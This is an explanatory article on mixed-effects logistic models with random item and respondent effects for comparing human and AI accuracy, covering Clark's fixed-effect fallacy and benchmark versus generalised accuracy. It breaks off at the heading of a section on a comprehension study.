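# Generalised linear mixed models with random item effects in comparisons of human and AI accuracy

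## The model and its terms

A generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) is a regression model for clustered outcomes that do not follow a normal distribution, such as right and wrong answers. Psychologists and linguists use it for experiments in which many people respond to the same words or sentences, and it also suits comparisons between people and AI systems that answer the same test questions. The model includes a shift for each question's difficulty and each respondent's ability, and the analyst estimates the difference between people and AI while accounting for both. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommended the method to AI evaluators in its *New Report*, which described it as long used in other fields but seldom in AI evaluation.

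### What raw percentages leave out

An *item* is one test question, sentence or word. A *unit* is one person or one AI system, and *agent* is the type of unit, human or AI. In the invented table below, two people and two AI systems answer four items, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Unit | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 4 |
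| Person B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| AI system A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 4 |
| AI system B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 4 |

The people got 5 of 8 answers right (62.5%) and the AI systems 4 of 8 (50%). Comparing these percentages directly treats the 16 answers as independent, but in this table answers to the same item strongly resemble each other. All four respondents solved item 1 and none solved item 4, so three of the answers to either item are enough to guess the fourth. Answers from the same respondent resemble each other only a little. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong. Of the 24 pairs of answers to the same item, 17 agree (71%), compared with 11 of the 24 pairs from the same respondent (46%) and 29 of the 72 pairs that share neither (40%).

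The percentages also leave out the spread within each group. The two AI systems differ from each other by two answers, which is more than the one-answer difference between people and AI as groups. With a different pair of AI systems, the other group could easily have scored higher.

Ordinary regression and analysis of variance assume that observations are independent. Singmann and Kellen (2019), in *An Introduction to Mixed Models for Experimental Psychology*, point out that violating this assumption does much more harm than violating others, such as normality. It usually makes standard errors too small and produces too many false positives. In real data the dependence can be very large. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares people and language models that judged whether conditional sentences were true. Its baseline model has a shift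 for each participant and one for each item. Removing the participant shifts worsened the fit by 1,264 on the chi-squared scale, and removing the item shifts worsened it by 2,143.8, where the usual threshold for significance is 3.84.

### Log-odds

The model treats each answer as a Bernoulli outcome, which is 1 (right) with probability p and 0 (wrong) with probability 1 − p. Effects cannot be added directly to p, because a respondent who is already right 95% of the time has no room to gain ten percentage points. The model therefore adds them to the *log-odds*, or logit, which can take any value from minus infinity to plus infinity. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer, p/(1 − p). A log-odds of x corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−x).

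| Log-odds | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 4.7% |
| −2 | 0.14 | 11.9% |
| −1 | 0.37 | 26.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| +1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| +2 | 7.39 | 88.1% |
| +3 | 20.1 | 95.3% |

The same increase in log-odds raises the probability by different amounts, depending on the starting point. Going from log-odds of 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, and going from 2 to 3 adds 7.

*Introduction to Generalized Linear Mixed-effects Models*, a teaching chapter, gives an example in which 41 children aged nine and ten learned 16 new words, half of them with the written form in view, and later had to spell them. The estimated log-odds of a correct spelling were −1.36 for words taught without the written form and 0.53 higher for words taught with it, so the estimated probability rose from 20% to 30%. The chapter uses this regression to show how to read a coefficient. The regression has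 no shifts for children or for words, so it treats the 1,263 answers as if each came from a different child.

### The equation

With both kinds of shift included, the model for a comparison of people and AI is

logit P(correct) = β0 + β1·agent + b_item + w_unit

with b_item ~ N(0, σ²) and w_unit ~ N(0, σ²_unit). The symbols mean the following.

- P(correct) is the probability that a given unit answers a given item correctly, and logit turns it into log-odds.
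- agent is 0 for a person and 1 for an AI system.
- β0, the intercept, is the log-odds that an average person answers an average item correctly.
- β1 is the difference in log-odds between AI systems and people. It is usually the quantity that the study is after.
- b_item is the item's shift, positive for an easy item and negative for a hard one.
- w_unit is the unit's shift, positive for a respondent who does better than the average of its own group.
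- N(0, σ²) and N(0, σ²_unit) are normal distributions with mean zero. The variance σ² measures how much items differ in difficulty, and σ²_unit how much respondents differ in ability.

Because b_item and w_unit move the intercept up or down for one item or one respondent, statisticians call them *random intercepts*.

The meaning of β0 and β1 depends on how the analyst codes agent. Some researchers code people as −1 and AI as +1, which makes β0 the midpoint between the two groups and β1 half the difference between them. A reader therefore has to check the coding before quoting a coefficient.

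Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, illustrate the addition with constructed reaction times in milliseconds. Their first subject responds to the first word in 466 ms, which is 522.2 for the population, minus 28.3 because the word gets faster responses than average, minus 26.2 because the subject is faster than average, minus 2.0 of residual noise. For right and wrong answers, the terms are added in log-odds, and the equation has no noise term. Instead, the answer is drawn at random in the last of three steps that De Boeck, Bakker and colleagues (2011) describe in *The Estimation of Item Response Models with the lmer Function*: adding up the terms, converting the total to a probability, and drawing a 1 or a 0 with that probability.

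Suppose that β0 = 0.5 and β1 = −0.5, round figures close to the log-odds of the raw percentages in the invented table. Suppose also that an easy item has b = +2, a hard item has b = −2, and the respondents are average for their group (w = 0). A person's log-odds of answering the easy item correctly are then 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, so the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−2.5) = 0.924.

| | Easy item (b = +2) | Average item (b = 0) | Hard item (b = −2) |
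|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 92.4% | 62.2% | 18.2% |
| Average AI system | 88.1% | 50.0% | 11.9% |

The difference in log-odds is 0.5 in every column. In percentage points, it is 4.3 on the easy item, 12.2 on the average item and 6.3 on the hard one. An AI system that is one unit better than the average of its group (w = +1) has log-odds of −1 on the hard item, a probability of 26.9%, so it does better than the average person on that item even though β1 is negative.

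Because of the curve, the average person's accuracy over the easy and the hard item is 55.3%, well below the 62.2% for an item of average difficulty. Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017), in *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*, trace this to Jensen's inequality, a general result about curved functions, which here means that converting the average log-odds to a probability does not give the average probability. The gap between people and AI is 12.2 points on an item of average difficulty but only 5.3 points averaged over the easy and the hard item. Both figures follow from the same coefficients, so an author who reports one needs to state which it is.

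The equation is also restrictive. Each item has the same shift for people and AI systems unless the analyst adds a random slope, and all items separate strong respondents from weak ones equally sharply. Test designers have models in which items differ in how sharply they separate respondents, and others in which respondents sometimes guess. De Boeck and colleagues explain that these fall outside the GLMM family, the first because they multiply parameters together and the second because they mix guessed answers with other answers.

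### Fixed and random effects

β0 and β1 are *fixed effects*: unknown constants, one value each for the whole study. The shifts are *random effects*, which vary from item to item or from unit to unit and follow a distribution. A model that contains both kinds is a "mixed" model. In experiments the fixed effects are normally what the researcher wants to know, and the random effects stand for whatever the researcher wants to generalise over, such as these particular people or these particular questions. Whether test questions qualify is a matter of dispute, since nobody draws them at random from a list of all possible questions.

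The software has to estimate only four parameters for the model above, β0, β1, σ² and σ²_unit, however many items there are. It calculates the individual shifts afterwards from the data and the estimated variances, rather than estimating them as parameters.

Item 4 in the invented table shows why this helps. No respondent answered it correctly, so its observed log-odds is minus infinity, and a model with a separate fixed effect for each item would push its estimate down without limit. If the item is a random effect, its estimate depends on the normal distribution assumed for the items as well as on its own four answers. With β0 and β1 as above, a standard deviation of 2 for the items, and the unit shifts held at zero, the most probable shift for item 4 is about −2.1. For item 1, which every respondent answered correctly, it is about +1.8. If forty respondents had failed item 4, half of them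 people and half AI systems, its shift would be about −4.0, because the answers would then influence the estimate more than the distribution would. Singmann and Kellen describe this as partial pooling, a compromise between treating all items as identical and estimating each one separately.

Singmann and Kellen put the practical minimum for estimating a distribution's variance at five or six items or respondents, and recommend at least 20 of each. They report that with only eight items, the chance of detecting a real effect stays below one half, even with unlimited participants and otherwise favourable conditions. Four items and four units, though enough to explain the model, are therefore too few to fit it.

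### Crossed and nested designs

Items are *crossed* with a factor if each item appears at every level of the factor, and *nested* in the factor if each item appears at only one level. In the invented table, every unit answers every item, so items are crossed with both units and agent. Units are nested in agent because each unit is either a person or an AI system.

When a person and an AI system answer the same item, subtracting the person's equation from the AI system's removes b_item and leaves β1 plus the difference between the two respondents' own shifts. If σ²_unit = 1 and there are two people and two AI systems, the difference between the average shifts of the two groups has variance 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and so a standard deviation of 1. That is twice the size of the effect in the example, and adding items does not reduce it. Adding 98 people reduces it only to about 0.71, because the two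 AI systems still contribute 1/2 to the variance. This agrees with a rule of thumb, passed on by Singmann and Kellen, that when one sample is much smaller than the other, enlarging the smaller one generally helps more.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit when they fitted models of this family to leaderboards of AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on computers. Tasks were nested in benchmarks, while many of the language models appeared on several. Each language model worked through a scaffold, the software that connects it to its tools, and most benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. Even adding infinitely many tasks of the same kind would have raised the reliability of the language models' rankings by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

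Nesting is a bigger problem when it affects items. If an Italian test has different questions from the English one, a difference in accuracy between the languages may only reflect the difficulty of the questions. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) avoids this with a matched design, in which language models solve instances of the same mathematical problem templates in several languages. Its statistical model has separate random intercepts for templates, languages and language models, among others, which separates the difficulty of a template from the difficulty of a language.

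### The notation in R

Most of the studies in this field fit their models in the statistical language R, and many report the model only as an R formula. The equation above becomes

`accuracy ~ agent + (1 | item) + (1 | unit)`

Baayen and colleagues read the tilde as "depends on". A term outside brackets is a fixed effect. Inside the brackets, 1 stands for the intercept and the vertical bar means "grouped by", so (1 | item) gives each item its own shift of the intercept. β0 does not appear because R includes it automatically. With the widely used package lme4, the full command is

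`glmer(accuracy ~ agent + (1 | item) + (1 | unit), family = binomial, data = answers)`

where "family = binomial" selects the Bernoulli outcome, with log-odds as the default scale.

The data must have one row per answer, with columns for the score, the item, the unit and the agent. The invented table becomes 16 rows. De Boeck and colleagues use a questionnaire in which 316 people responded to 24 statements about cursing, scolding and shouting, which makes 7,584 rows. A missing answer has no row, and the analyst does not need to fill it in or drop the respondent. Crossed and nested factors can be written the same way in the formula as long as every item has a unique label. If an Italian question and an unrelated English one are both labelled "item 7", the software will give them a single shift.

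De Boeck and colleagues show that the Rasch model of psychological testing is a GLMM with random respondents and fixed items. In the Rasch model, the log-odds of a right answer is the respondent's ability plus the item's easiness (textbooks usually write ability minus difficulty). The model used here also makes the items random and adds agent as a predictor, and Hardy and colleagues accordingly call their own models random-item Rasch models.

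### The share of variance due to items

Researchers often want to know how much of the variation in performance comes from the items. The usual answer is

σ² / (σ² + σ²_unit + π²/3)

The last term covers everything the shifts do not explain. Each answer can be treated as the result of a hidden continuous score, equal to the model's log-odds plus a random disturbance. The answer is right when the score exceeds zero. This is the same model as before if the disturbance follows the standard logistic distribution, whose variance is π²/3, or about 3.29. With σ² = 4 and σ²_unit = 1, items account for 4/(4 + 1 + 3.29) = 0.48, or 48% of the variance in the hidden score. Respondents account for 12% and the disturbance for the other 40%.

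The share depends on what else is in the model. In De Boeck and colleagues' questionnaire, the variance was 1.88 between people and 0.21 between statements about what people would actually do, which gives shares of 35% and 4%. The statements' share was small because the model's fixed effects for the type of behaviour, for wanting versus doing, and for who was to blame had absorbed most of the differences between statements.

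The share also describes the hidden score, which nobody observes. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, a study of diabetes trials in British general practice, cautions against treating the hidden-scale figure as the correlation between recorded outcomes, for example when planning a sample size. In the example above, with average accuracy at 50%, two respondents' recorded answers to the same item correlate at only about 0.33, although the items' share is 0.48. Nakagawa and colleagues add that π²/3 does not change with the average accuracy p. To describe variation in the recorded answers, they replace it with 1/(p(1 − p)), which is never less than 4 and reaches 11.1 when p is 90%. At that accuracy, the items' share falls from 48% to about 25%.

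## Are test questions a sample? From Clark's 1973 critique to NIST's 2026 report

A random item effect treats a test's questions as a sample from a larger population of questions. Psychologists had argued about this assumption for decades, starting with experiments on words, before AI evaluators took it up.

### Clark's argument

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether people read nouns faster than verbs, and times 41 people on 41 nouns and 41 verbs. In the 1960s, the usual analysis checked whether the difference was consistent across people. If it was, other people would probably also read these nouns faster than these verbs, but the analysis didn't test whether the difference would hold for other nouns and verbs. If the chosen nouns happen to be shorter than most, nearly everyone will read them quickly, and testing more people will only make the experimenter more confident of a wrong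 conclusion.

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", taking up a point that Coleman had made in 1964. Researchers had treated people as a random effect but words as a fixed one, as if the 82 words were the whole language. Clark's answer to how many researchers had made the mistake was "almost everyone", according to an article in the Dutch journal *Tijdschrift voor Taalbeheersing*.

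Baayen and colleagues explain that the materials in such an experiment have to be a sample because the link between a word's sound and its meaning is arbitrary and speakers can combine words without limit, so no experiment can include every word or sentence. They add that psychologists want to know about language users everywhere and so already treat participants as random, even though most are recruited by convenience from the local university. The same reasoning covers any material an experimenter selects. A blog post, *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, extends it to faces, voices, pictures and logic problems.

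### F1, F2 and min F′

Clark's remedy used analysis of variance (ANOVA), which divides the variation between conditions by the variation expected by chance to give a ratio, F. With two conditions, F is the squared difference between their averages divided by the squared standard error of that difference.

Say that people read the nouns 6 milliseconds faster on average. The experimenter can calculate the standard error in two ways. Averaging over words gives one difference per person, and the spread of those differences might imply a standard error of 2 ms. Averaging over people gives one reading time per word, and the spread of those times might imply a standard error of 3 ms. The by-people and by-words ratios are then

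F1 = 6²/2² = 9 and F2 = 6²/3² = 4.

Clark combined them into a single statistic:

min F′ = F1·F2/(F1 + F2) = (9 × 4)/(9 + 4) = 36/13 = 2.77.

This is the same as adding the two squared standard errors, since 6²/(2² + 3²) is also 36/13. The combined standard error, here about 3.6 ms, is always larger than either separate one, so min F′ is always smaller than both F1 and F2.

In this example, the result is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold by F1 and by F2, but not by min F′. With 41 people and 82 words, F1 has 40 degrees of freedom for error and a p-value of 0.005, while F2 has 80 and a p-value of 0.049. The degrees of freedom for min F′ are (F1 + F2)²/(F1²/80 + F2²/40) = 169/1.41, or about 120, and its p-value is 0.10. With F1 at 9, F2 would have to be about 7 for min F′ to reach significance.

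Min F′ is an approximation from below of a more exact ratio, the quasi-F or F′, which takes longer to compute. Min F′ is slightly too strict because the standard errors for people and for words both include the random noise of single responses, so adding them counts that noise twice. In simulations, Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that min F′ came very close to F′, but that both were very conservative when words or people varied little. They also found that F1 and F2 could each produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases. A short calculation shows that, at the 5% level, F1 gives a false positive half the time if words contribute about seven and a half times as much variance as everything else together.

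Many researchers adopted a simpler rule and accepted a difference if F1 and F2 were both significant. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, objected that this rule has no justification and that Clark never recommended it. The rule also produces too many false positives, according to the abstract reprinted in Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen's 2006 corrigendum. The problem is worst when people and words contribute equal variance and other noise is negligible. Each test then accounts for only half of the true variance, and in large samples both tests are significant about 17% of the time even when there is no true difference.

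### Matched and counterbalanced items

Raaijmakers and colleagues also argued that when the experimenter controls the differences between items by matching or counterbalancing, F1 is the correct test and a separate analysis by items is unnecessary. This objection matters more for comparisons of people and AI than their first.

Suppose a test has 20 Italian questions and 20 different English ones, and the difficulty of questions has a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale. The difference in average difficulty between the two sets then has a standard deviation of √(4/20 + 4/20) = 0.63, so a language effect of 0.5 would be hard to distinguish from an unlucky choice of questions. In a counterbalanced design, half of the respondents answer set A in Italian and set B in English, and the other half do the reverse. Each question is then used equally in both languages, so its difficulty cancels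 out. Matching aims for the same result with different questions by pairing each Italian question with an equally difficult English one.

When people and AI systems answer the same questions, differences in question difficulty cancel out of the comparison, but they cancel completely only if the effect is the same for every question. *A further look at "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003) discusses counterbalanced designs in which only some questions show the effect. Suppose the effect is 1 on half of the questions and 0 on the rest. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation across questions is also 0.5, so the average effect in a new set of 20 questions would have a standard error of 0.5/√20 = 0.11. F1 leaves this uncertainty out. A mixed model can account for it with a random slope for questions, which Barr and colleagues (2013) urged researchers to include. Questions that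 are hard for people but easy for AI systems produce the same kind of uncertainty.

Matching also narrows the population. If an experimenter keeps only nouns and verbs of equal length and frequency, the result applies only to nouns and verbs that can be matched in this way. The reply to Clark is right that good design can greatly reduce the error, but researchers still need to consider the items when they draw conclusions about new questions.

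### One model in place of two tests

Baayen and colleagues proposed replacing F1, F2 and min F′ with a single model in which people and items are crossed random effects. The older methods had less statistical power, handled missing answers poorly, and required different procedures for continuous and categorical outcomes. Multilevel models already existed, but textbooks mostly described nested data. Bates, one of the three authors, had developed software that could fit models with crossed effects.

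They demonstrated the model on the constructed reaction times mentioned earlier. Three subjects respond to each of three words twice, once after a short delay and once after a long one, which makes 18 responses. Because they built the data themselves, they could compare the model's estimates with the true values and with the spread of the shifts they had put in.

| Quantity | In the constructed data | Model's estimate |
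|---|---|---|
| Average response, long delay | 522.2 ms | 522.1 ms |
| Effect of the short delay | −19.0 ms | −18.9 ms |
| Standard deviation between words | 24.5 ms | 24.8 ms |
| Standard deviation between subjects | 28.1 ms | 28.3 ms |
| Standard deviation between subjects in the delay effect | 9.7 ms | 11.7 ms |
| Correlation of subjects' speed with their delay effect | −0.71 | −1.00 |
| Standard deviation of the remaining noise | 8.6 ms | 10.1 ms |

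Most of the estimates are close, but the correlation of exactly −1.00 is a warning that the model has more parameters than three subjects can support. Removing the random slope and its correlation with the intercept worsened the fit by 2.96 on the chi-squared scale, which is not significant for two parameters (p = 0.23), so the authors kept the simpler model.

The same kind of comparison can show whether a random item effect is needed at all, which Baayen and colleagues call an empirical question. If it shows that items differ by more than chance, that is a reason to include item shifts in the model, however the items were chosen. But a model's fit cannot show whether the items represent a larger population.

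### Why ANOVA on percentages misleads

Reaction times are continuous, but answers to test questions are right or wrong. Researchers used to convert these answers to percentages and run an ANOVA on the percentages. Jaeger (2008), in *Categorical data analysis*, showed that this can give spurious results.

One problem with using ANOVA on percentages is that confidence intervals can extend below 0% or above 100%. *Mirror symmetry and aging*, a study of visual perception, gives the example of an average accuracy of 90% with an interval from 65% to 115%. Another problem is that chance variation depends on the accuracy itself. For 20 independent answers, the standard error is 11.2 percentage points when the true accuracy is 50% and 4.9 points when it is 95%. ANOVA assumes the same variance in every condition, so it overstates the uncertainty for easy questions and understates it for hard ones.

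Percentages can also create an interaction, in which one factor appears to change the effect of another. Suppose AI systems are better than people by 1 on the log-odds scale on both hard and easy questions.

| | People | AI systems | Gap in log-odds | Gap in percentage points | Gap after arcsine transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 50.0% | 73.1% | 1 | 23.1 | 0.240 |
| Easy questions | 88.1% | 95.3% | 1 | 7.2 | 0.133 |

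With enough data, an ANOVA on the percentages would show that AI's advantage depends on difficulty. Many researchers tried to solve such problems by taking the arcsine of the square root of each proportion, which makes the variances more equal. After the transformation, the gap on hard questions is still nearly twice the gap on easy ones (last column), and Jaeger found that the transformation does not prevent spurious results.

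The percentage-point differences in the table are real, and a school deciding whether to use an AI tutor may care more about them than about log-odds. But an unequal gap in percentage points does not prove that AI systems have a special strength on hard questions.

Jaeger recommended mixed logit models, another name for the GLMM used here. These models made Baayen and colleagues' approach suitable for answers scored as right or wrong.

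### False positives in simulated experiments

Murayama, Sakaki and colleagues (2014), in *Type-1 error inflation in the traditional by-participant analysis to metamemory accuracy*, measured the effect of ignoring variation between items in studies of whether people can predict their own memory. In a typical experiment, participants study a list of words, rate how likely they are to remember each one, and later try to recall them. Researchers then calculate how well each participant's ratings predicted recall, and use a t-test to see whether the average is above chance. Like F1, this analysis treats only the participants as a random sample.

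The simulations used 20 to 80 participants and 10 to 70 words, with 5,000 runs for each combination of sample sizes. In the simulated population, ratings had no relation to memory on average, so every significant result was a false positive. A sound test at the 5% level should produce one in about 5% of runs. Words varied in how easy they were to remember, and this variance was about a third that of the random noise. Ratings of the same word by different participants correlated at 0.3, since people tend to agree on which words look memorable.

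In the worst cases, the t-test produced false positives in more than 30% of the experiments. The rate rose with more participants and fell with more words. In any short list, the words that look memorable will by chance be slightly easier or harder to recall than the others. This difference is real for that list and affects every participant, so a t-test with more participants is more likely to detect it. The results were similar for all ten measures of accuracy that the authors tried. The mixed model's false positive rate stayed close to 5%, especially when they tested the effect by comparing models with and without it. Dividing the estimate by its standard error instead gave slightly too many false positives in small samples.

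Without any differences between words in the simulation, both methods had a false-positive rate of about 5%, so including an unnecessary item effect did little harm. When ratings and memory were related, the mixed model's power to detect the relationship was similar to that of the t-test in most cases, and greater when both samples were large.

Another of their simulations resembles a test with different questions in each language. Participants saw two sets of words, for example emotional and neutral ones, and the analysis compared how well ratings predicted recall in each set. The true relation between ratings and recall was the same in both sets, but the by-participant analysis again found false differences too often. Here, adding words did not solve the problem.

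These figures depend on the chosen variances, and they concern the link between two measurements of the same person, whereas a comparison of humans and AI concerns a difference between groups. When people and AI systems answer the same questions, the inflation would come from how much the gap between humans and AI varies from question to question, so it could be much smaller or larger than 30%.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

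AI evaluators face Clark's problem whenever they report a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that the score might estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is a system's expected accuracy on exactly the questions in the benchmark. *Generalised accuracy* is its expected accuracy on all potential questions similar to those. The best estimate is often nearly the same for both, but the uncertainty differs.

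For a language model, even benchmark accuracy is uncertain, because most systems choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, describe this with a simple model. Question i has a probability p_i that the system answers it correctly. The probabilities vary between questions with mean μ and variance σ², and the system answers each of n questions k times. The variance of its average score is

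(μ − μ² − σ²)/(nk) + σ²/n.

Here σ² is the variance of the probabilities p_i, unlike the σ² of the GLMM, which is on the log-odds scale. A single answer to question i has variance p_i(1 − p_i), which averages μ − μ² − σ² over all questions. The first term is therefore the variation between runs, which shrinks with every additional answer. The second term comes from the choice of questions and does not depend on k.

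For a benchmark of 100 questions with μ = 0.7 and σ² = 0.1, the numerator of the first term is 0.7 − 0.49 − 0.1 = 0.11. The variance is 0.11/100 + 0.1/100 = 0.0021 with one run per question and 0.11/1,000 + 0.1/100 = 0.00111 with ten.

| Runs per question | Variance between runs | Variance from the choice of questions | Standard error, generalised accuracy | Standard error, benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
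| 1 | 0.00110 | 0.00100 | 4.6 points | 3.3 points |
| 10 | 0.00011 | 0.00100 | 3.3 points | 1.0 point |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.00100 | 3.2 points | 0 |

Ten runs reduce the standard error of generalised accuracy by little more than a quarter, and no number of runs can bring it below 3.2 points. Adding questions helps far more, since one answer to each of about 190 different questions gives the same precision as the 1,000 answers from ten runs.

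If the benchmark is the target, the questions are not a sample, so the σ²/n term disappears and the last column contains only the variation between runs. An evaluator can then measure accuracy as precisely as the budget allows, but the conclusion applies only to those 100 questions.

Confusing the two targets can lead to serious errors. Suppose that a system is equally good at two kinds of question, and an evaluator tests it on 100 questions of each kind, with the values above, but counts only the variation between runs. The evaluator would still find a significant difference 54% of the time with ten runs per question, and 77% of the time with fifty. More answers to the same items make the false result more likely, as Murayama and colleagues found when the answers came from more participants.

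The experiments by Zhang and colleagues show how much repetition helps in practice. They tested four open language models on four benchmarks of between 541 and 12,187 questions, and compared a single answer per question with 50 random ones. If all answers were independent, 50 times as many would divide the standard error by about seven. Instead, it fell by between 9% and 50%. The largest reduction was for Ministral 8B on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, where the standard error halved from 1.82 to 0.91 points. The smallest was for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MMLU-Pro, from 0.44 to 0.40. (The single answers came from a setting in which the model always chooses the most probable next word, so the scores themselves also differ slightly.)

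### Results for 22 language models

Keller and colleagues applied the distinction to 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, which has advanced questions in biology, physics and chemistry; BIG-Bench Hard, which has reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual knowledge test.

NIST compares three ways of calculating confidence intervals on GPQA-Diamond. The first takes a simple average and divides the standard deviation of the results by √n. The second, which NIST calls regression-free, also starts from average scores but uses several runs per question. The third uses a GLMM.

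| Target | Width of the confidence intervals |
|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | Simple average much wider than regression-free |
| Generalised accuracy | Simple average widest, regression-free narrower, GLMM narrowest |

The variance formula explains most of this order. With one run per question, its two terms add up to μ(1 − μ)/n, which is 0.0021 in the example. The simple average method estimates this same variance, so its interval is valid for generalised accuracy. The interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy because it includes the variance from the choice of questions. Additional runs narrow the interval for both targets.

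The GLMM gains further precision through additional assumptions, such as a normal distribution for the item shifts. NIST reports that a well-specified GLMM gives estimates similar to those of the regression-free method, with less uncertainty. The narrower interval is an advantage only if the assumptions hold, and NIST adds that a GLMM offers some ways to check them. To estimate generalised accuracy, an evaluator also has to average the model's predictions over all questions. With an intercept of 0.5 and an item standard deviation of 2, generalised accuracy is about 58%, compared with 62% for an average question.

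NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Suppose that two systems score 70% and 74% on the same 100 questions, with ten runs each and the run-to-run variance from the earlier example. For benchmark accuracy, the 4-point difference has a standard error of 1.5 points and is significant. If the gap between the systems varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error for generalised accuracy is 3.3 points, and a new set of questions could reverse the order.

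The GLMM also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. A group of the tested models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: "Penguins in a Table", which contains word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", in which models judge whether a logical argument is valid. The models were more consistent on each question in "Penguins in a Table" than in "Formal Fallacies", but their accuracy varied more between questions.

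This difference affects whether an evaluator should add questions or repeat runs. At an accuracy of 83%, the two kinds of variance add up to 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.141. Suppose that differences between questions account for 0.11 of this on a task like "Penguins in a Table" and 0.03 on one like "Formal Fallacies" (the split is invented). With 100 questions and one run, the standard error of generalised accuracy is 3.8 points on both tasks. Ten runs reduce it to 3.4 points on the first and 2.0 on the second. Repeating runs is therefore worthwhile for "Formal Fallacies", but a better estimate for "Penguins in a Table" requires more questions.

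On GPQA-Diamond, the model's item shifts estimated each question's difficulty. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 language models. The question writers' difficulty labels matched these estimates poorly. Questions labelled as hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert level had almost the same median difficulty, and the undergraduate questions had the widest spread. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

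Because the relation is weak, two sets of GPQA-Diamond questions balanced by the writers' labels could still differ considerably in difficulty for AI systems. A researcher who balances sets this way may believe that difficulty no longer matters, as in the designs that Raaijmakers and colleagues defended. Using the same questions for every respondent avoids the problem.

### Questions that nobody drew at random

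All of this assumes that the questions are independent draws from a population. Real benchmarks rarely satisfy this assumption, because developers write the questions or collect them from existing sources.

The usual defence of treating test questions as a sample is that psychologists generalise from students who volunteered, and few would prefer an analysis that treats those students as the whole of humanity. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the wider population of people exists whether or not anyone runs an experiment, while "all questions similar to these" is defined only by how the authors produced the questions. Read most literally, generalised accuracy describes what the same authors would find if they wrote another set by the same method. The σ²/n term measures the chance variation between such sets, but not what would change if authors with other ideas about what makes a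 good question wrote the test.

Even on this reading, the questions must be independent of each other, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that questions from the same subject or source may not be. Suppose the 100 questions in the example consist of ten groups of ten, each based on one textbook chapter, and the difficulties of questions in the same group correlate at 0.2. The variance from the choice of questions is larger by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. With ten runs per question, the standard error rises from 3.3 to 5.4 points. An analyst who knows the groups can add a random intercept for chapters. If the groups are unknown, the interval is too narrow, and the analyst can't detect this from the output.

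Winter and Grice (2021), in *Independence and generalizability in linguistics*, warn against treating mixed models as an automatic solution to such problems. A mixed model accounts only for the sources of variation that the analyst includes, and the study design keeps some sources out of the data altogether. They discuss the claim that younger speakers swear more than older ones. If a single swear word accounts for the difference, the general claim is wrong, but no statistical method could reveal this in a study that recorded only that word. Similarly, a benchmark with only multiple-choice questions cannot show how accuracy would change if respondents had to write out their answers.

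The way questions are selected can also bias the comparison. If test developers keep only questions that an earlier AI system failed, the items represent only questions of that kind, and the estimated gap between people and AI will be less favourable to AI than it would be on unfiltered questions. Modelling items as random effects does not correct this, because the selection shifts the average and the random effect describes only the spread around it.

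An analyst can treat the template instances in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* as a sample with some confidence, although people still chose the templates. Other tests have a finite population of questions, such as an official bank of 400 for a driving licence. If an evaluator draws 100 of them at random, the variance from the choice of questions shrinks to about three quarters of its usual value, because a quarter of the bank is already in the test. If the evaluator uses all 400, this variance is zero and benchmark accuracy equals generalised accuracy.

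For hand-written questions, treating items as random is still the better choice whenever the conclusion is about an ability rather than one particular test. Simulations by Murayama and colleagues suggest that leaving out random item effects can do a lot of harm, while including them does little if items turn out not to matter. The resulting interval is best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, since it covers chance differences between questions but not differences between question writers or selection rules.

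A researcher can also test the sampling claim by asking a different team to write a second set of questions from the same description. With 100 questions in each set, ten runs per question and the variances used above, a system's scores on the two sets should differ by less than about 9 points in 95% of cases. A larger difference would be evidence that the two sets do not come from the same population.

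## A comprehension test of seven language models and 400 people: how the model is fitted

Researchers comparing people and AI choose the AI systems as well as the questions, and usually have far fewer systems than questions. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) gave the same 40 questions to seven language models and 400 people, and compared them using a GLMM with random intercepts for items and units. They tested six models in December 2023 and the seventh, Gemini, in February 2024, so the results describe chatbots of that time.

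### The test

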